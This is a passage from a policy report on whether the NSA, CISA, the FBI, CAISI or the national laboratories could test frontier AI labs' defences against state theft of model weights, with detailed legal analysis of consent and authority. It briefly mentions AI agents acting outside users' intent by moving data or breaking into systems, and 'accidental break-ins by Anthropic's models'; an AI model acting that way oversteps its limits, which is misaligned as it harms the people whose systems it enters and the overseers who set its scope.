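The office defines security broadly enough to cover a lab assessment. According to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the definition includes protecting models and training data from theft and damage throughout development. The office's formal mission is narrower, covering only national security systems and the defence industrial base. A lab that sold nothing to the military would fall outside that mission, even if a foreign state badly wanted its weights. But the NSA also states a more general goal of defending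 the nation's AI together with industry, so its staff may have some room to help such a lab.

Most of the NSA's visible work on AI security is written guidance, often produced with allies. In November 2023 the agency joined Britain's NCSC, CISA and other partners in publishing guidelines for developing AI systems securely, which the NSA presented as help for developers, providers and system owners. In April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center published the first guidance it had led, with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. That guidance was for organisations using AI built by others, not mainly for the labs.

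Two publications from autumn 2026 are more relevant to frontier developers. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. In October the center, with NIST, CISA and others, released guidance that sets out ten practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside the user's intent, for example by moving sensitive data or breaking into other systems (NSA, 2026). Following these practices might help a lab notice when files leave its network, but they are about the lab's own models rather than foreign intruders. The guidance that Congress ordered in section 6601 would cover such intruders if the NSA wrote it for developers.

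The clearest public statement about direct contact with the labs is from September 2024. Kristina Walter, then head of the Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies", which she didn't name. She said the NSA would share what it knew about states that target AI or misuse it, and the companies could do what they wanted with the information. By then Nakasone had left the NSA and joined OpenAI's board, but Walter said her team had not dealt with him in that role.

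Walter also insisted that the center's partnerships with companies play no part in American hacking operations. That assurance matters to a lab with foreign customers, who may wonder what else an intelligence agency does with its access, but neither the lab nor its customers can easily check it.

The center's place in the NSA may change again. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) cites reports that the agency planned to start creating several "mission centers" in October, including one for AI, and to have them fully working in January 2027. The article does not explain how the existing center would fit in.

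### What "access to all the models" means

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to every model. Defense One suggests three meanings of "access", none of which would involve the NSA examining a developer's defences.

The NSA could use a model through the company's own service, as federal customers had been able to do with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models since that month. It could also run a version in a government environment, which would increase the risk of theft, or get access to a model to test the security of the government's own classified networks.

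Kosiba was speaking mainly about how the NSA could adopt AI faster. NSPM-11 had recently directed agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and to buy from a range of suppliers, so by "all" he may mostly have meant that he wanted a choice. He didn't claim the power to compel anyone. His ambition could still complicate a later security assessment. As an important customer, the NSA could ask a lab hard questions about its defences, but it might hesitate to publish damning findings about a supplier whose newest model it wanted.

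### What a state-grade test would add

Nevo proposes quarterly government exercises that would include physical break-ins and deception as well as hacking. These exercises are a good model for a test against a state-level attacker. The NSA's services for contractors cover only part of what such a test would cover.

| What a state might attack | Closest NSA service | What the service leaves out |
|---|---|---|
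| Systems open to the internet | External scans | Flaws that nobody has yet reported |
| The internal research network | Automated tests, described as being for small businesses | Skilled attackers who adapt over months |
| Insiders | The same tests, which can imitate a malicious employee | Bribery, coercion and secret recording |
| Employees who might be tricked | Blocking of known malicious sites; warnings | An actual attempt to deceive staff |
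| Buildings | None | Break-ins and hidden listening devices |
| Hardware | None | Tampering with chips or servers |

The research network is probably the most serious omission for a lab, because the lab trains its models and keeps much of its code there. External scans stop at the edge of the company's network. The automated tests go further in, but the company configures them itself and could leave out the most important machines. The tests also might not suit a large training cluster, since the NSA built the service for companies with no testing expertise.

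The insider tests can show how many files a dishonest engineer could reach with an ordinary login, which would help a lab decide whose access to cut. They wouldn't show whether colleagues would notice someone copying those files, and they wouldn't find a hidden recorder of the kind the FBI alleges in the OpenAI case.

The NSA has hardware skills that it doesn't include in its standard package. Jami Wise, the deputy chief of its China Strategy Center, told a conference in 2024 that the agency had known hackers were targeting a partner company's product. It bought one of the devices for its own experts to examine and worked with four industry partners to reduce the danger. The NSA was responding to a known threat, whereas a lab would want somebody to check its servers before any threat was known.

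The NSA can serve a thousand companies because commercial providers and automated tools do most of the scanning and testing. Adding every frontier lab to the programme would therefore take few extra resources. But the NSA would need its own skilled hackers to test even one lab the way a foreign intelligence service would attack it, and it also needs those hackers for operations abroad.

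## What does the law allow the NSA to do inside a US company's network?

The law lets the NSA do very little inside a US company's network without an invitation. Its two missions are collecting foreign communications and protecting the government's most sensitive computer systems, and an AI lab's ordinary network falls under neither. A lab can invite the NSA in, but it can only give permission for what it controls, and its systems also carry customers' messages and run on other companies' machines and software.

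### Two missions, neither of which covers an ordinary lab

The legal source of both missions is *Executive Order 12333* (1981), last amended in 2008. It directs the NSA to collect signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other signals, for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The order treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person", much like a citizen, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. The NSA may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of US persons, which include Anthropic's patching of its servers.

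The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs much of the surveillance in the United States. Section 702, which Congress has to renew periodically, has let the government require American communications companies to help it collect the messages of particular foreigners abroad. This can involve extensive access to a company's systems, but the NSA couldn't use Section 702 to examine the company's defences because it only covers obtaining messages.

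The NSA can still warn a lab, without touching its network, when its spying abroad shows that a foreign service is targeting the lab. Even then, Greer (2010) asked which legal restrictions apply when the NSA links foreign hacking methods to American internet addresses, and how it would protect Americans' identities when it shares warnings in real time. A foreign hacker may well attack a lab through hijacked American machines, so a useful warning could identify the machines' owners.

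For the second mission, the order makes the NSA Director the "National Manager" for national security systems. *44 U.S.C. § 3552* (2020) defines these as systems that an agency, or a contractor or other organisation acting on its behalf, uses or operates for a sensitive purpose. The fuller wording that NIST reproduces lists these purposes as intelligence work, related cryptology, command of military forces, weapons, and anything critical to military or intelligence missions, but excludes routine business such as payroll. Systems that hold classified information also count.

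The definition of a national security system applies to individual systems, not whole companies. If a lab runs a model for the Pentagon on a classified network, that installation qualifies, but the cluster where the lab trains its commercial models does not, even if the same engineers maintain both.

The definition of a national security system includes systems that an agency merely "uses", which could cause trouble. Federal staff use some commercial models through the developer's ordinary service, so on a literal reading, an intelligence analyst's questions might turn the developer's servers into a national security system. That reading would cover a large part of the commercial internet, and a court would probably resist it. But the government is itself unsure where the boundary lies in some cases. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-12, set up a working group to determine which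 of the civilian agencies' systems count.

The NSA also helps defence suppliers. In its policy on Americans' privacy, the NSA (2022) includes the defence industrial base in its cybersecurity mission and cites a 2020 Pentagon memorandum as authority to assist suppliers "upon request". It offers its free services on this basis. The NSA can therefore help a lab with a military contract if the lab asks, but it still has no right to enter a lab's network without being asked.

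### What NSPM-12 changed

The main rules for the second mission were previously in NSD-42, the White House's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990). On 12 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSD-42 and a 2022 memorandum by President Biden, and replaced both with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

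Under NSPM-12, a committee made up of the NSA, the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office sets standing rules for national security systems. The NSA can also issue emergency directives on its own. If it reasonably suspects a substantial threat to a system, or has intelligence that an adversary intends to attack one, it can direct the head of the agency responsible for that system to take "any lawful action" to protect it.

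These directives can cover a contractor's system if it is "used or operated by another entity on behalf of an agency", which would include a lab's classified installation. NSD-42 already covered systems that contractors operated and directed agencies to make sure contractors secured them, but an emergency directive can require changes at short notice.

Lawyers may disagree about how directly such an order binds the company. The National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) says a directive can "flow directly to a contractor" without the contractor's consent. This goes slightly further than the memorandum, under which the NSA addresses its directive to the head of an agency, and the agency would then have to rely on its contract to make the company comply. The difference may matter little in practice, because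 the article also warns that contractors with poor security risk being found in breach of contract, given bad performance ratings and sued for false claims to the government. The NSA could have the Pentagon demand a repair to a lab's classified installation, but it could not use the same power over the lab's training cluster or office chat.

NSPM-12 also drops two explicit limits that were in NSD-42. NSD-42 gave the NSA no authority to examine another agency's facilities without the approval of that agency's head, whereas NSPM-12 requires the NSA only to advise the agency's chief information officer before it examines a system. NSD-42 also ruled out any authority over the security of systems other than national security systems, and NSPM-12 has no such sentence. The second omission probably makes no legal difference to a lab, because NSPM-12 ties the NSA's powers to national security systems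 and disclaims any change to existing law. But a company's lawyer can no longer point to a clear sentence that rules out such authority.

### What a company's consent can and cannot cure

To test a lab's network at the lab's invitation, the NSA needs a law or directive that makes the test part of its job, and permission from everyone whose rights the test would affect. The lab's consent provides only some of that permission. For the directive, the NSA can rely on NSPM-11, whose section 4(c) allows joint red-team exercises with willing companies. Executive Order 12333 also lets the president assign the intelligence agencies further duties related to intelligence. Before June 2026, it would have been harder to explain why the NSA was testing a lab that sold nothing to the military.

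*CNO Legal Authorities*, a released NSA slide briefing, lists the Constitution, the Wiretap Act and FISA among the agency's "key authorities & restrictions". Consent works differently under each law.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Courts accept a search without a warrant if somebody with authority over the place freely agrees, but only within the limits of what that person agreed to. A lab's executives can agree to a search of the lab's servers, offices and work accounts, but not of an engineer's own phone. Customers' data is a harder case, because a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails that a provider stores for them. The same reasoning could easily extend to chatbot conversations, though the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

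**The Wiretap Act** restricts the interception of messages in transit. Officials may intercept a message if one party to it consents, but the owner of the network is not automatically a party. A lab could argue that it is a party because the customer is writing to the lab's own model. That argument seems reasonable for a simple chat, but it is weaker for a conversation that several colleagues share or for a customer's email that the model reads through a connected account.

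Two exceptions might help, but neither fits well. A provider's employees and agents may intercept messages when necessary to protect the provider's property, but whether visiting NSA staff could count as a lab's agents is untested. The owner of a computer may also authorise officials to monitor an intruder, but this exception requires a real investigation, so it would suit a suspected foreign break-in better than a simulated one.

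**The Stored Communications Act** protects stored messages. A provider can authorise others, such as testers, to enter its storage systems. But a separate section bars a service open to the public from knowingly giving the government the contents of customers' messages, unless the customer consents or another exception applies. One exception allows disclosure that is necessary to protect the provider's property. A lab could rely on it, but would struggle to show that disclosure was necessary if the testers could have used invented messages instead. Congress wrote the act in 1986 with email and remote data processing in mind, and lawyers can dispute which of its categories, if any, covers a chatbot.

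A lab might be able to get customers' consent through its terms of service, which the NSA's privacy policy lists among the acceptable ways to document consent. Courts may require more. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a case over the scanning of Gmail messages, because Google's terms did not clearly show that users had agreed to the scanning. Terms that mention only "security testing" might not cover testing by an intelligence agency.

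The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. If a lab consents, the NSA can test the lab's own machines without violating the act. The act also exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of an American law enforcement or intelligence agency. The NSA could not use this exemption to test an unwilling lab, because the exemption does not itself grant authority and the agency would need it from another source.

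A more realistic problem is that an invited tester might stray from the lab's network into a supplier's. The government could argue that the exemption still applies because the test as a whole was lawful, and the supplier could answer that nobody had authorised entry to its machines. There is little case law on the exemption, so it would be safer to get the supplier's permission in advance.

**The Defense Department's rules on US persons** govern what the NSA may collect and keep. Under the NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022), an annotated copy of the department's manual, the agency may intentionally collect information about a US person only when it needs the information for an authorised intelligence mission and the information fits one of 13 categories, which include consent. If the NSA incidentally collects information about other US persons, it can generally keep it for up to five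 years while deciding whether it may keep it permanently.

Whether these rules apply depends on the NSA's role. The manual doesn't cover its work as National Manager, but it does apply once the agency makes security information available for intelligence analysis. So the NSA's security staff may pass findings to its intelligence analysts, under conditions. It isn't clear which rules would govern a test under section 4(c), because a lab's commercial network is not a national security system and the test isn't meant to gather intelligence. The agreement with the lab would have to settle this.

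The requirements for consent have become stricter. A 1982 Department of Defense regulation let people consent orally, or by implication if they had adequate notice. The NSA's 2022 policy requires express, documented consent where an agreement is needed, except in emergencies, and the NSA must approve the agreement before collection starts. The policy needs updating because it cites NSD-42, which is no longer in force, and a 2014 edition of a Department of Defense directive that *DoDD 5240.01* (2024) has since replaced.

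### Working through CISA or the FBI

The NSA can also lend its experts to a civilian agency under Executive Order 12333, which allows intelligence agencies to provide equipment, technical knowledge and expert staff to any federal department. The NSA's general counsel must approve each loan of experts. NSPM-12 also allows the NSA to work with CISA and NIST, but only as part of its duties for national security systems.

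If CISA arranged a test with a lab, NSA specialists could therefore join CISA's team. The lab would deal mainly with a civilian agency, but the NSA would gain no power that CISA lacked. The order also bars intelligence agencies from asking others to do what they may not do themselves. The lab's consent would have the same gaps, because customers have not agreed to let CISA read their messages either.

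The FBI can seek access to a company's network when it suspects a crime or spying. The NSA may take part in law enforcement work to investigate or prevent foreign intelligence activities, so it could help the FBI study malicious software from a lab's servers after a theft. With narrow exceptions, the FBI is the only intelligence agency that may carry out physical searches in the United States without consent. But a warrant requires evidence about a particular case, so neither agency could use one for a routine check of a lab with no sign of a break-in.

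### An invited test, step by step

Suppose a lab asks the NSA to find out whether a foreign intelligence service could steal model weights from its training cluster. The cluster shares a login system, storage and network links with the lab's public chat service, and the lab rents some of the machines from a cloud company. The lab has no military contract, so the NSA relies on section 4(c).

| Step | Whose permission is needed? | What stays out of scope? |
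|---|---|---|
| Agree the test | An authorised lab executive, in writing; an NSA official approves the agreement | Every system that the agreement doesn't list |
| Probe the lab from the internet | The lab, and the cloud company for rented machines | The cloud company's other customers |
| Trick staff into revealing passwords | The lab, for work accounts | Private phones and email accounts |
| Get in through rented office software | The lab and the software supplier | The supplier's other customers |
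| Move through the shared login system | The lab | Real customers' accounts |
| Watch traffic on shared links | The lab, and a party to each message | Live customer chats |
| Open the shared storage | The lab for entry; customers for the contents of their messages | Stored chats |
| Copy the weights | The lab | The real weights |
| Place a tester among the staff | Senior lab officials, who must know that the tester works for the NSA | Influencing how the lab runs its business |

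The testers can do most of this with invented material. They can copy a dummy file as large as the weights to see whether anybody notices the transfer. They can move through the login system with accounts the lab has created for them. The insider exercise can still be realistic because Executive Order 12333 requires the NSA to disclose a tester's affiliation only to appropriate officials of the organisation, so the colleagues being tested need not be told.

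Shared links are the hardest part. A real spy would record everything that passed over them and look for passwords. If the NSA did the same, it would collect customers' chats, and the lab's consent might not cover that. The lab could build a copy of the shared system and fill it with artificial traffic, but the copy may lack the mistake that makes the real one vulnerable. Or the lab's own security staff could do this step on the live system while NSA specialists advised them without seeing any messages. That would be legally safer, though the NSA might not want to explain its best methods to people without security clearances.

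Nevo's proposed exercises include physical break-ins, which are also legally awkward for the NSA. Its annotated manual marks several techniques as off limits to the agency, including concealed monitoring, physical searches and physical surveillance. Those rules arguably aren't meant for a break-in that the owner has requested, but the lab would probably do better to ask the FBI or a private firm to do it.

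The agreement should also require testers who accidentally come across customers' messages to stop, tell the lab and delete any copies, rather than keep them for the five years that the manual may allow. If testers use AI agents, technical controls should enforce the written limits, to avoid a repeat of the accidental break-ins by Anthropic's models.

Intelligence agencies have to report certain possible federal crimes to the Attorney General, whatever their agreement with a lab says. A test that the lab requested could therefore lead to a criminal referral about one of its employees or customers.

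### The objection to an intelligence agency in domestic networks

Civil-liberties groups object to the NSA's presence in domestic networks partly because outsiders can see so little of what it does. According to a 2013 NSA fact sheet quoted by The Intercept (2014), the agency conducts most of its signals intelligence solely under Executive Order 12333 rather than under FISA, which provides judicial oversight. The American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawsuit and requests have led to the release of many such documents, noted that the executive branch both issued the order and implements it. An opinion article, Common Dreams' *New Documents Shed Light on One of the NSA's Most Powerful Tools* (2014), mentioned speculation that the government also relied on the order for surveillance inside the United States. Such speculation shows why an NSA promise to look only at a lab's defences might not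 satisfy everyone.

The security mission has also expanded before. Under NSDD-145, a 1984 White House directive, officials reviewed the security of systems that handled "sensitive" government information as well as classified information. Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which put a civilian body, now NIST, in charge of standards for most federal computers. The limits in NSD-42 followed three years later, so their absence from NSPM-12 is likely to worry people who remember that dispute.

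More recent complaints concern AI. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that NSPM-11 replaced detailed protections for civil liberties with general language, and that it refers to the privacy of "American citizens" although noncitizens have rights too. EPIC was criticising how agencies will use AI rather than the offer to help labs with security, but the same memorandum authorises both. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray similarly noted that Executive Order 14409 leaves the decision on covered models to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

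The NSA can answer that it has several layers of internal control. It runs a civil liberties and privacy programme that applies to all its staff (NSA, 2021), and a separate policy provides for periodic compliance reviews of its cybersecurity work as well as its spying (NSA, 2021). Its general counsel and inspector general also look for violations, and reports of possibly unlawful activity go to an oversight board that advises the president. An invited test has a further safeguard that secret surveillance lacks, because the company knows about the test, helps set its limits and can keep its own record of what the testers do.

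Outsiders can't enforce most of these controls. Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's manual both state that they create no rights enforceable in court. Congress does allow people to sue the government for wilful violations of the Wiretap Act or the Stored Communications Act, but a customer would first have to find out that testers had read their messages. A lab could help by announcing that a test had taken place and having an independent auditor confirm that no customer data left its systems.

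The lab's foreign customers have more reason to worry than its American ones, since most of the rules protect US persons. If a company voluntarily gives the NSA information about someone who appears to be an American, the agency normally has five years to evaluate it. The limit can be 25 years for information about a foreigner that may also mention Americans. A lab that sells to European banks or governments would therefore have both a commercial and a legal reason to separate its chat service from its training cluster before inviting the NSA to test its security.

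## Could CISA, the FBI or the Commerce Department do the work instead?

CISA already has clear statutory authority to test a lab's defences if the lab asks, and it has published the results of similar tests at other organisations. The FBI investigates thefts, while CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluates models. None of the three can force a lab to accept a security assessment, and the NSA probably knows more than any of them about how the most capable states break in.

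| Body | What could it do at a lab today? | Under what authority? | Could the lab refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Test defences, advise, help after a break-in | Statute | Yes, and so could CISA |
| FBI | Investigate theft and spying, warn the company | Criminal and counterintelligence law | It could decline an interview but not a search warrant |
| CAISI | Evaluate models | Voluntary agreements | Yes |
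| Energy Department's national laboratories | Host models, supply testers | Contracts and partnerships | Yes |

### CISA can help a company that asks

Under the U.S. Code section *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, CISA provides technical assistance and risk management support to private organisations "upon request". It must keep teams that can identify security risks, look for intruders and recommend improvements. A lab can ask for this help without the military contract it would need for the NSA's free services, and a president can't withdraw CISA's authority to provide it by rescinding a memorandum.

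However, no lab has a right to a test, because CISA's Director has "sole and unreviewable discretion" over whom the agency helps. The statute also mentions continuous monitoring only for operators of industrial control systems that support critical national functions. A data centre's power and cooling equipment might count, but a lab's research network probably wouldn't. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's idea of a CyberSentry-style monitoring scheme for AI developers might therefore need an amendment to the statute or a broad reading of CISA's general power to help.

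CISA can also issue subpoenas, but only to find out who owns a vulnerable machine. If it finds a server on the internet with a known flaw, believes the flaw affects critical infrastructure and can't identify the owner, it can subpoena the internet provider for the customer's name, address, subscriber number and type of service. It needs a subpoena because a privacy law generally stops providers from giving customer information to the government without legal process, as CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023) explains. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems, and CISA must notify the owner within seven days of getting the information.

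CISA's subpoena power could help a lab that had forgotten about a rented server. But CISA couldn't use it to examine the lab, because the subpoena can't demand security records or entry to a building, and CISA can't issue one once it knows who owns the machine.

CISA's strongest tool, the binding operational directive, can order agencies to fix a particular flaw by a deadline. Directives reach only federal agencies because they rest on CISA's duty to protect federal information systems, set out in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*). If a lab ran a chatbot for a civilian agency, a directive could make the agency get that installation secured, but it couldn't make the lab update its own training cluster. CISA publishes the list of flaws that agencies must fix, so the lab can still use it as free advice.

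### What a CISA red team found

In August 2026 CISA published the results of red-team tests at two organisations that had requested them, a water utility and an organisation in government services and facilities. According to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), CISA ran the tests at the same time and used nearly identical methods, which makes the results unusually easy to compare.

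The government services organisation never noticed the attack. Its security staff faced thousands of routine alerts and were unsure who had the authority to act. The utility's staff isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, and later blocked an attempt to reach the network that controls the utility's equipment. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, attributes the difference to the utility's staff knowing what normal activity looked like and being able to act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget.

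CISA's team nevertheless took full control of both networks and reached cloud accounts at both organisations, including the email of every employee at the utility. However, Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, reports that the utility stopped the first intrusion, so the team switched to an "assumed-breach" test, which assumes an attacker is already inside. The test therefore showed how far an intruder could go, but not that CISA's team could have broken in on its own. Such a test would still be useful for an AI lab, because a dishonest employee also starts from inside.

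CISA spent three months on an earlier red-team test at a critical infrastructure organisation, according to GBHackers' *CISA Details Red Team Assessment Including TTPs & Network Defense* (2024). CISA also runs a more demanding kind of test, called SILENTSHIELD, in which its team first simulates a long hacking campaign by a foreign state without telling the defenders. The team measures how long such an attacker could stay in the network, then works directly with the organisation. CISA used SILENTSHIELD on a federal civilian agency in early 2023. A lab could presumably agree to the same kind of test if a few executives kept it secret from the lab's defenders.

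CISA gave both organisations in the 2026 tests a detailed private report and didn't name them in the public one. It would struggle to keep a frontier lab anonymous, because there are so few that a description of the lab's network could identify it. CISA might have to test several labs before publishing anything, or publish only general lessons.

### What labs would have to tell CISA

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with the government and one another by giving them privacy and liability protections. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. Congress has since extended it only until 11 December 2026.

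The House version of the defence bill would extend the cyber information-sharing law through 2035, and 35 business associations asked negotiators on 1 November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The extension is stalled in the Senate, where a vote to start debating its defence bill failed in July. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, also insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

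A lapse wouldn't end CISA's power to test a lab's security on request, because that power comes from a different statute. But a lab's lawyers would have more reason to hesitate before telling CISA or a rival lab about an attack in progress.

A separate law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, will require covered companies to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* reports that the agency missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final rule and sent it to the White House budget office for review on 1 October. Companies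 have no duties under the law until the rule takes effect, which is expected in early 2027 according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

A large AI developer would probably be covered as an information technology company, although that depends on the final criteria. The theft of its model weights should count as a substantial loss of confidentiality. If CISA believes a covered company has failed to report an incident, it can ask the company for information. It can issue a subpoena if the answer is inadequate and, if the company still refuses, refer the matter to the Attorney General.

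This will probably be CISA's strongest compulsory power over a lab, and it could provide some of the mandatory reporting that the Super Intelligence Force is considering. But a lab that had never detected an intruder would have nothing to report.

### The FBI investigates theft

The FBI leads counterintelligence work inside the United States and investigates theft of trade secrets. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who steals a trade secret can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. Model weights and unpublished training techniques, the two things a spy would most want from a lab, can both qualify as trade secrets.

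With a court's approval, the FBI can search offices and accounts or, in a spying case, secretly monitor a suspected foreign agent. But weak passwords aren't a crime, so the FBI couldn't use these powers for a routine check of a developer's security.

The bureau also briefs companies through its field offices and through InfraGard, its partnership with people who work in critical infrastructure. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that FBI officials have warned that China and other states are targeting American AI companies. A private briefing can be more useful than a public warning because it can identify the group or method involved. But the FBI sometimes has to withhold what a company most needs to know, for example when it is secretly watching an employee it suspects.

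Investigating a breach is different from assessing defences, even if both involve reading the same server logs. Investigators start with a suspected offence, trace the route the thief took, and collect evidence that can be used in court. An assessor doesn't need an incident to start, and looks for every route a thief might take. In the case of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, the FBI needs to establish who put it there and who received the recordings. An assessor would ask why nobody had searched the meeting room, and would check the other rooms too.

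Investigations also come late, so a conviction may deter future thefts but can't reverse the one being prosecuted. In March 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets, which they said he had begun copying in May 2022.

The FBI and the lab may also disagree about when to cut off an intruder. Agents may prefer to leave the intruder's access open for a while to learn who is behind the intrusion, whereas the lab will want to close it at once.

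Trade secret law gives prosecutors some interest in a lab's defences, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Measures can meet that standard and still fall far short of stopping a foreign intelligence service. The requirement might even discourage labs from requesting assessments, since a defence lawyer could cite a damning report as evidence that a lab's measures weren't reasonable. An agency that tests labs would need to consider how to prevent its findings from being used this way, though a lab that had quickly fixed the faults would have a strong counterargument.

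### CAISI tests models

CAISI has more publicly known formal agreements with frontier developers than any other US agency. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* says these two agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

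On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, including in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

NIST does not describe any of this work as an examination of a developer's own security. According to the announcement, the research will "advance the state of AI security", which could include protecting model weights, but the activities it lists are about evaluating models and improving products. The MeriTalk headline *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* could mislead readers into thinking that officials will test the companies' networks.

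The evaluations may also add to what needs protecting. Developers frequently give CAISI models with some or all of their safeguards removed, so that evaluators can see what the models can do. These versions would be especially useful to a thief, who wouldn't have to remove the safeguards. Someone should check how securely the developer and CAISI handle them, whether they run on the company's machines or the government's.

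CAISI could assess developers' security only with their consent, because it has no power to enter a company or punish one. An analyst quoted in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* said that CAISI had far fewer technical staff and less computing power than the big companies. Its advantages are that five leading developers already deal with it and that its parent agency, NIST, routinely writes technical standards. CAISI and NIST seem better suited to writing a public security standard for labs and negotiating access for the testers than to imitating a foreign intelligence service.

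### The national laboratories as hosts or testers

The Energy Department's national laboratories, which include the three that look after America's nuclear weapons, could host a developer's most sensitive models in their own secure buildings or send specialists with security clearances to test the developer's defences.

Hosting has already begun on a small scale. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, and Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million for the laboratories and industry to build AI models for science together. CSIS expects both sides to benefit, because the laboratories have decades of scientific data and AI companies are short of good training data.

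CSIS mainly worries that these partnerships put two attractive targets close together. The laboratories keep classified nuclear weapons systems on isolated networks, but much AI work happens on less restricted research systems around them. A hacker who broke in to steal a company's model might also get information related to nuclear weapons. Even if the hacker wanted only the model, US officials could mistake the intrusion for spying on the nuclear arsenal and retaliate more strongly. CSIS thinks this danger could deter some attackers, but that seems a poor reason to accept it, since deterrence would depend on attackers knowing which systems they were in.

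Each partner that shares data with a laboratory also adds a way to steal that data without attacking the laboratory itself. CSIS points to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. CSIS recommends strict approval and identity checks for anyone who joins the administration's planned science cloud, and would keep the most sensitive data at the laboratories.

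Using laboratory staff as testers would avoid most of these problems, because they could examine a developer's systems without moving its models. Many already hold security clearances, and Sandia has run a red team for government clients since the 1990s. By law, CISA is also supposed to seek expertise from the national laboratories, where practicable, when it helps organisations. Most of the laboratories are federally funded research centres, the kind of institution Liu wants to use to check the NSA's model tests. But a laboratory that depends on OpenAI's models for its research might not be the best judge of OpenAI's security, so CISA would need to choose testers from a laboratory without a close partnership with the company.

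### Who should lead?

A lab would find it easier to agree to an assessment led by a civilian agency such as CISA. CISA doesn't collect foreign intelligence, so it has less reason than the NSA to keep secret a software flaw it finds in a lab. The lab could also more easily explain a CISA assessment to a foreign customer, such as a European bank that uses its models. CISA's authority is clearer too. Congress has expressly told it to help private organisations that ask, while the NSA would have to rely on a presidential memorandum to test a lab with no military business.

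These advantages are smaller than they first appear. Customers' consent is as much a problem for CISA as for the NSA. By law, CISA's cybersecurity centre includes representatives of the intelligence agencies and law enforcement, so a suspicious foreign customer may see little difference between the two agencies. Some Americans also distrust CISA, as Paul's demand for a speech provision suggests.

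The argument for using the NSA is that it knows how states attack, including some things CISA's testers may not know. A lab that passed a CISA test would have good reason to feel safer from criminals, but it would learn much less about whether it could withstand a top-priority operation by a state such as China.

That argument matters most for a lab that already has very good defences. The limited public evidence suggests that most developers are at around RAND's level 2, and CISA's team took over both networks it tested in 2026. Neither belonged to an AI company, and a frontier lab might do better. But if a lab failed a CISA test, it wouldn't need the NSA to show that a foreign intelligence service could get in. It would make sense for CISA to test labs first and for the NSA's specialists to test only those that passed, which would also leave the specialists more time for other work.

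Several arrangements and proposals already combine civilian and intelligence agencies:

- Nevo's plan for SL5 leaves the attacks to military and intelligence agencies but includes CISA in staff screening and hardware testing.
- CAISI leads a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members include the NSA, CISA and several national laboratories. Its experts advise on model evaluations and can take part in them, while CAISI holds the agreements with the developers.
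- Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse set up under Executive Order 14409, brings together the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon to work with AI developers and infrastructure operators on software flaws that AI has discovered. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes participation as voluntary.

The taskforce is probably the best model for assessing labs. A lab would sign one agreement with a civilian agency, which could then bring in specialists from elsewhere in government. Gold Eagle is a less reliable basis for assessments because, according to industry groups, it depends on the protections of the 2015 information-sharing law. NSPM-11, by contrast, leaves CISA and CAISI out of its partnerships with labs.

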